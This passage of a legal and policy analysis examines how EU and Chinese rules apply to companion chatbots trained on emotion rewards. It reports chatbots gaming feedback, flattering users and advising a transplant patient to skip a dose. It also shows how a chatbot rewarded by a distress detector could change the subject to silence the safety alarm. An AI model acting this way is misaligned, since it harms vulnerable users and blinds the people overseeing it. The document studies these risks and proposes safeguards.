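For a companion launched before August 2026, the main change in December is therefore that its output must be marked. Two new bans also take effect on 2 December 2026, one on sexual or intimate images of real people made without their consent and one on child sexual abuse material. They affect companions that generate images but are unrelated to emotion rewards.

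The postponed high-risk duties matter more. William Fry's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* explains that emotion recognition is always high-risk where it isn't banned. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, meet standards for training data and keep technical documentation. How far these duties would apply to the reward depends on what counts as the system. If regulators treated the detector and the chatbot as one system, the company would have to consider what the chatbot learns from being rewarded for detected happiness. If only the detector counted, the company might have to examine the detector's errors but not the flattery it encourages in the chatbot.

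A voice companion that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 will also be exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. Chatbot companies retrain often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether another round of emotion training counts as a significant change.

### When raising a mood becomes illegal manipulation

The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), applies to text and voice alike. It has four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

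1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

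According to the European Commission's guidelines, a system can fall under the ban even if no human intended it to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully" in the rule. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns to "game" training on human feedback. The chatbots of Williams and colleagues did this with simulated ratings, and the same reasoning should cover a chatbot that games an emotion reward. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

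An emotion reward doesn't break this rule by itself, because making people happier is not the same as distorting their decisions. The ban covers the chatbot's behaviour and the resulting harm, and applies to the training objective only indirectly. Three cases show how much the ban's application depends on the harm.

The job-seeker believes Reply B and sends the same flawed application to the next employer. The reply is misleading and may have changed her decision. But one more rejection is unlikely to count as significant harm, so ordinary flattery would usually be legal.

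The transplant patient in the experiments by Williams and colleagues happily skips a dose on the chatbot's advice. If a real companion chatbot gave that advice, the EU ban would probably apply, since losing the transplanted organ is plainly significant harm. The patient's good mood would not be a defence. The European Commission gives a similar example of a well-being chatbot that exploits a user's vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water until they have a heart attack.

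A third user gradually stops seeing friends because the companion is always pleasant. The guidelines state that psychological harm can build up slowly and go unnoticed at first. An authority would still need a plausible causal link between the chatbot's technique and the harm. Even the four-week ChatGPT trial left it unclear whether heavier use made people lonelier.

Under the guidelines, authorities usually judge manipulation by its effect on an average member of the affected group. That test could miss a chatbot that encourages harmful plans in only 2% of its users. When manipulation is personalised, authorities can also examine its effect on specific individuals. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness is not on that list, so a lonely adult would depend mainly on the general ban on manipulation.

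A company can also argue that the manipulation was incidental if it took appropriate measures to prevent significant harm. Companies therefore have a reason to test the chatbot before release, but passing standard sycophancy tests should not count for much, since those tests missed the harm in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

National authorities enforce the ban in most cases. The EU's AI Office is responsible when the same company, or companies in the same group, built both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain, but people manipulated by a chatbot may not realise it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

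EU consumer law may be easier to apply to milder cases. It covers unfair practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they otherwise wouldn't, and it doesn't require significant harm. If a companion chatbot told a lonely user that it would be heartbroken without a subscription, the company could face a consumer case even if the AI Act's conditions weren't met.

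### China's rules for emotional companions

Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the final text, they apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and offer continuing emotional interaction.

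China's definition covers a companion chatbot whether its users type or speak. It would exclude most booking systems, even those trained with an emotion reward. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists automated customer service as an example of what the rules exclude, because it doesn't provide continuing emotional interaction. The EU's definition could do the opposite, covering a booking system that measures anger in callers' voices but not a companion that reads only its users' text messages.

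Article 13 of China's rules requires providers to promptly identify safety risks to users and respond to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Latham & Watkins also describe measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) includes emotional dependence among the risks it gives as background to the rules.

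A company would find it hard to meet these duties without inferring its users' emotional states. It has to analyze what people write to detect despair, and also track their behavior over time to detect dependence, looking for longer sessions, late-night use or remarks such as "you're the only one I can talk to." It would still miss some of the people at risk because emotion detectors make errors.

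*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), describes these as the first Chinese rules to treat "anthropomorphic inducement", the influence a chatbot gains by seeming human, as the central risk. On this reading, regulators are concerned with how a companion uses the relationship, and cheering someone up is not a problem in itself. Telling the job-seeker that only the companion understands her looks much more like inducement than telling her that she deserved the job, which may be mere comfort.

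Article 19 also requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert. Some companion apps respond to a goodbye with emotional appeals, which works against the article's purpose.

These duties mostly concern how the service behaves and how the provider responds to risk, but an assessor could also ask what the company rewards its chatbot for, during checks under these rules or during a separate ethics review. China Daily reports that the rules establish security assessments, algorithm filing with the authorities, and a "sandbox" platform for testing services safely. The ethics review measures, issued on 2 April 2026, turn general principles into procedures that officials can verify, according to 段 and colleagues.

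When one company trains a model with an emotion reward and another builds a companion app on it, it may be unclear which is responsible. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the Measures don't define the regulated parties clearly enough, and they propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. They also find the criterion for vulnerable groups too simple and want it to include users' mental condition. This would protect a dependent 40-year-old who isn't covered by the rules for minors and the elderly, but it would require providers to learn even more about their users' mental health.

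### One detector as both alarm and reward

A detector built to protect users can also supply an emotion reward. Let $p_t$ be the estimated probability that a user is in serious distress after message $t$. A safety team might alert a member of staff whenever $p_t$ exceeds 0.7. With one more line of code, a training team could use the same estimates as an emotion-change reward:

$$r_t = p_{t-1} - p_t$$

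Suppose the job-seeker writes that she no longer sees the point of anything, and $p$ is 0.80. If the chatbot asks what she means, she describes her despair more openly and $p$ rises to 0.85. The alarm stays on, but the reply earns −0.05. If the chatbot instead changes the subject to her favourite series, she plays along and $p$ falls to 0.30, which earns +0.50 and turns off the alarm, although she feels no better. These numbers are invented, but the incentive follows from the formula. If a company trains its chatbot on the same detector it uses to protect people, the chatbot could learn to keep the detector from noticing users who need help.

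The company could reduce this risk by keeping the alarm on until a staff member has read the conversation. It could also exclude such conversations from training and use a separate safety detector whose scores never enter the reward. An inspector could check all of this in the training code and logs. The problem may be harder to spot in the conversations themselves, because a chatbot that cheerfully changes the subject may look harmless.

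EU law can create the same difficulty. To show that it took appropriate measures against harm, a company may need to recognise which users are vulnerable. If it does this by analysing their voices, it is operating an emotion recognition system and takes on the legal duties that apply to one. Analysing their typed words avoids those duties and gives the company the same kind of score, which it could use as a reward.
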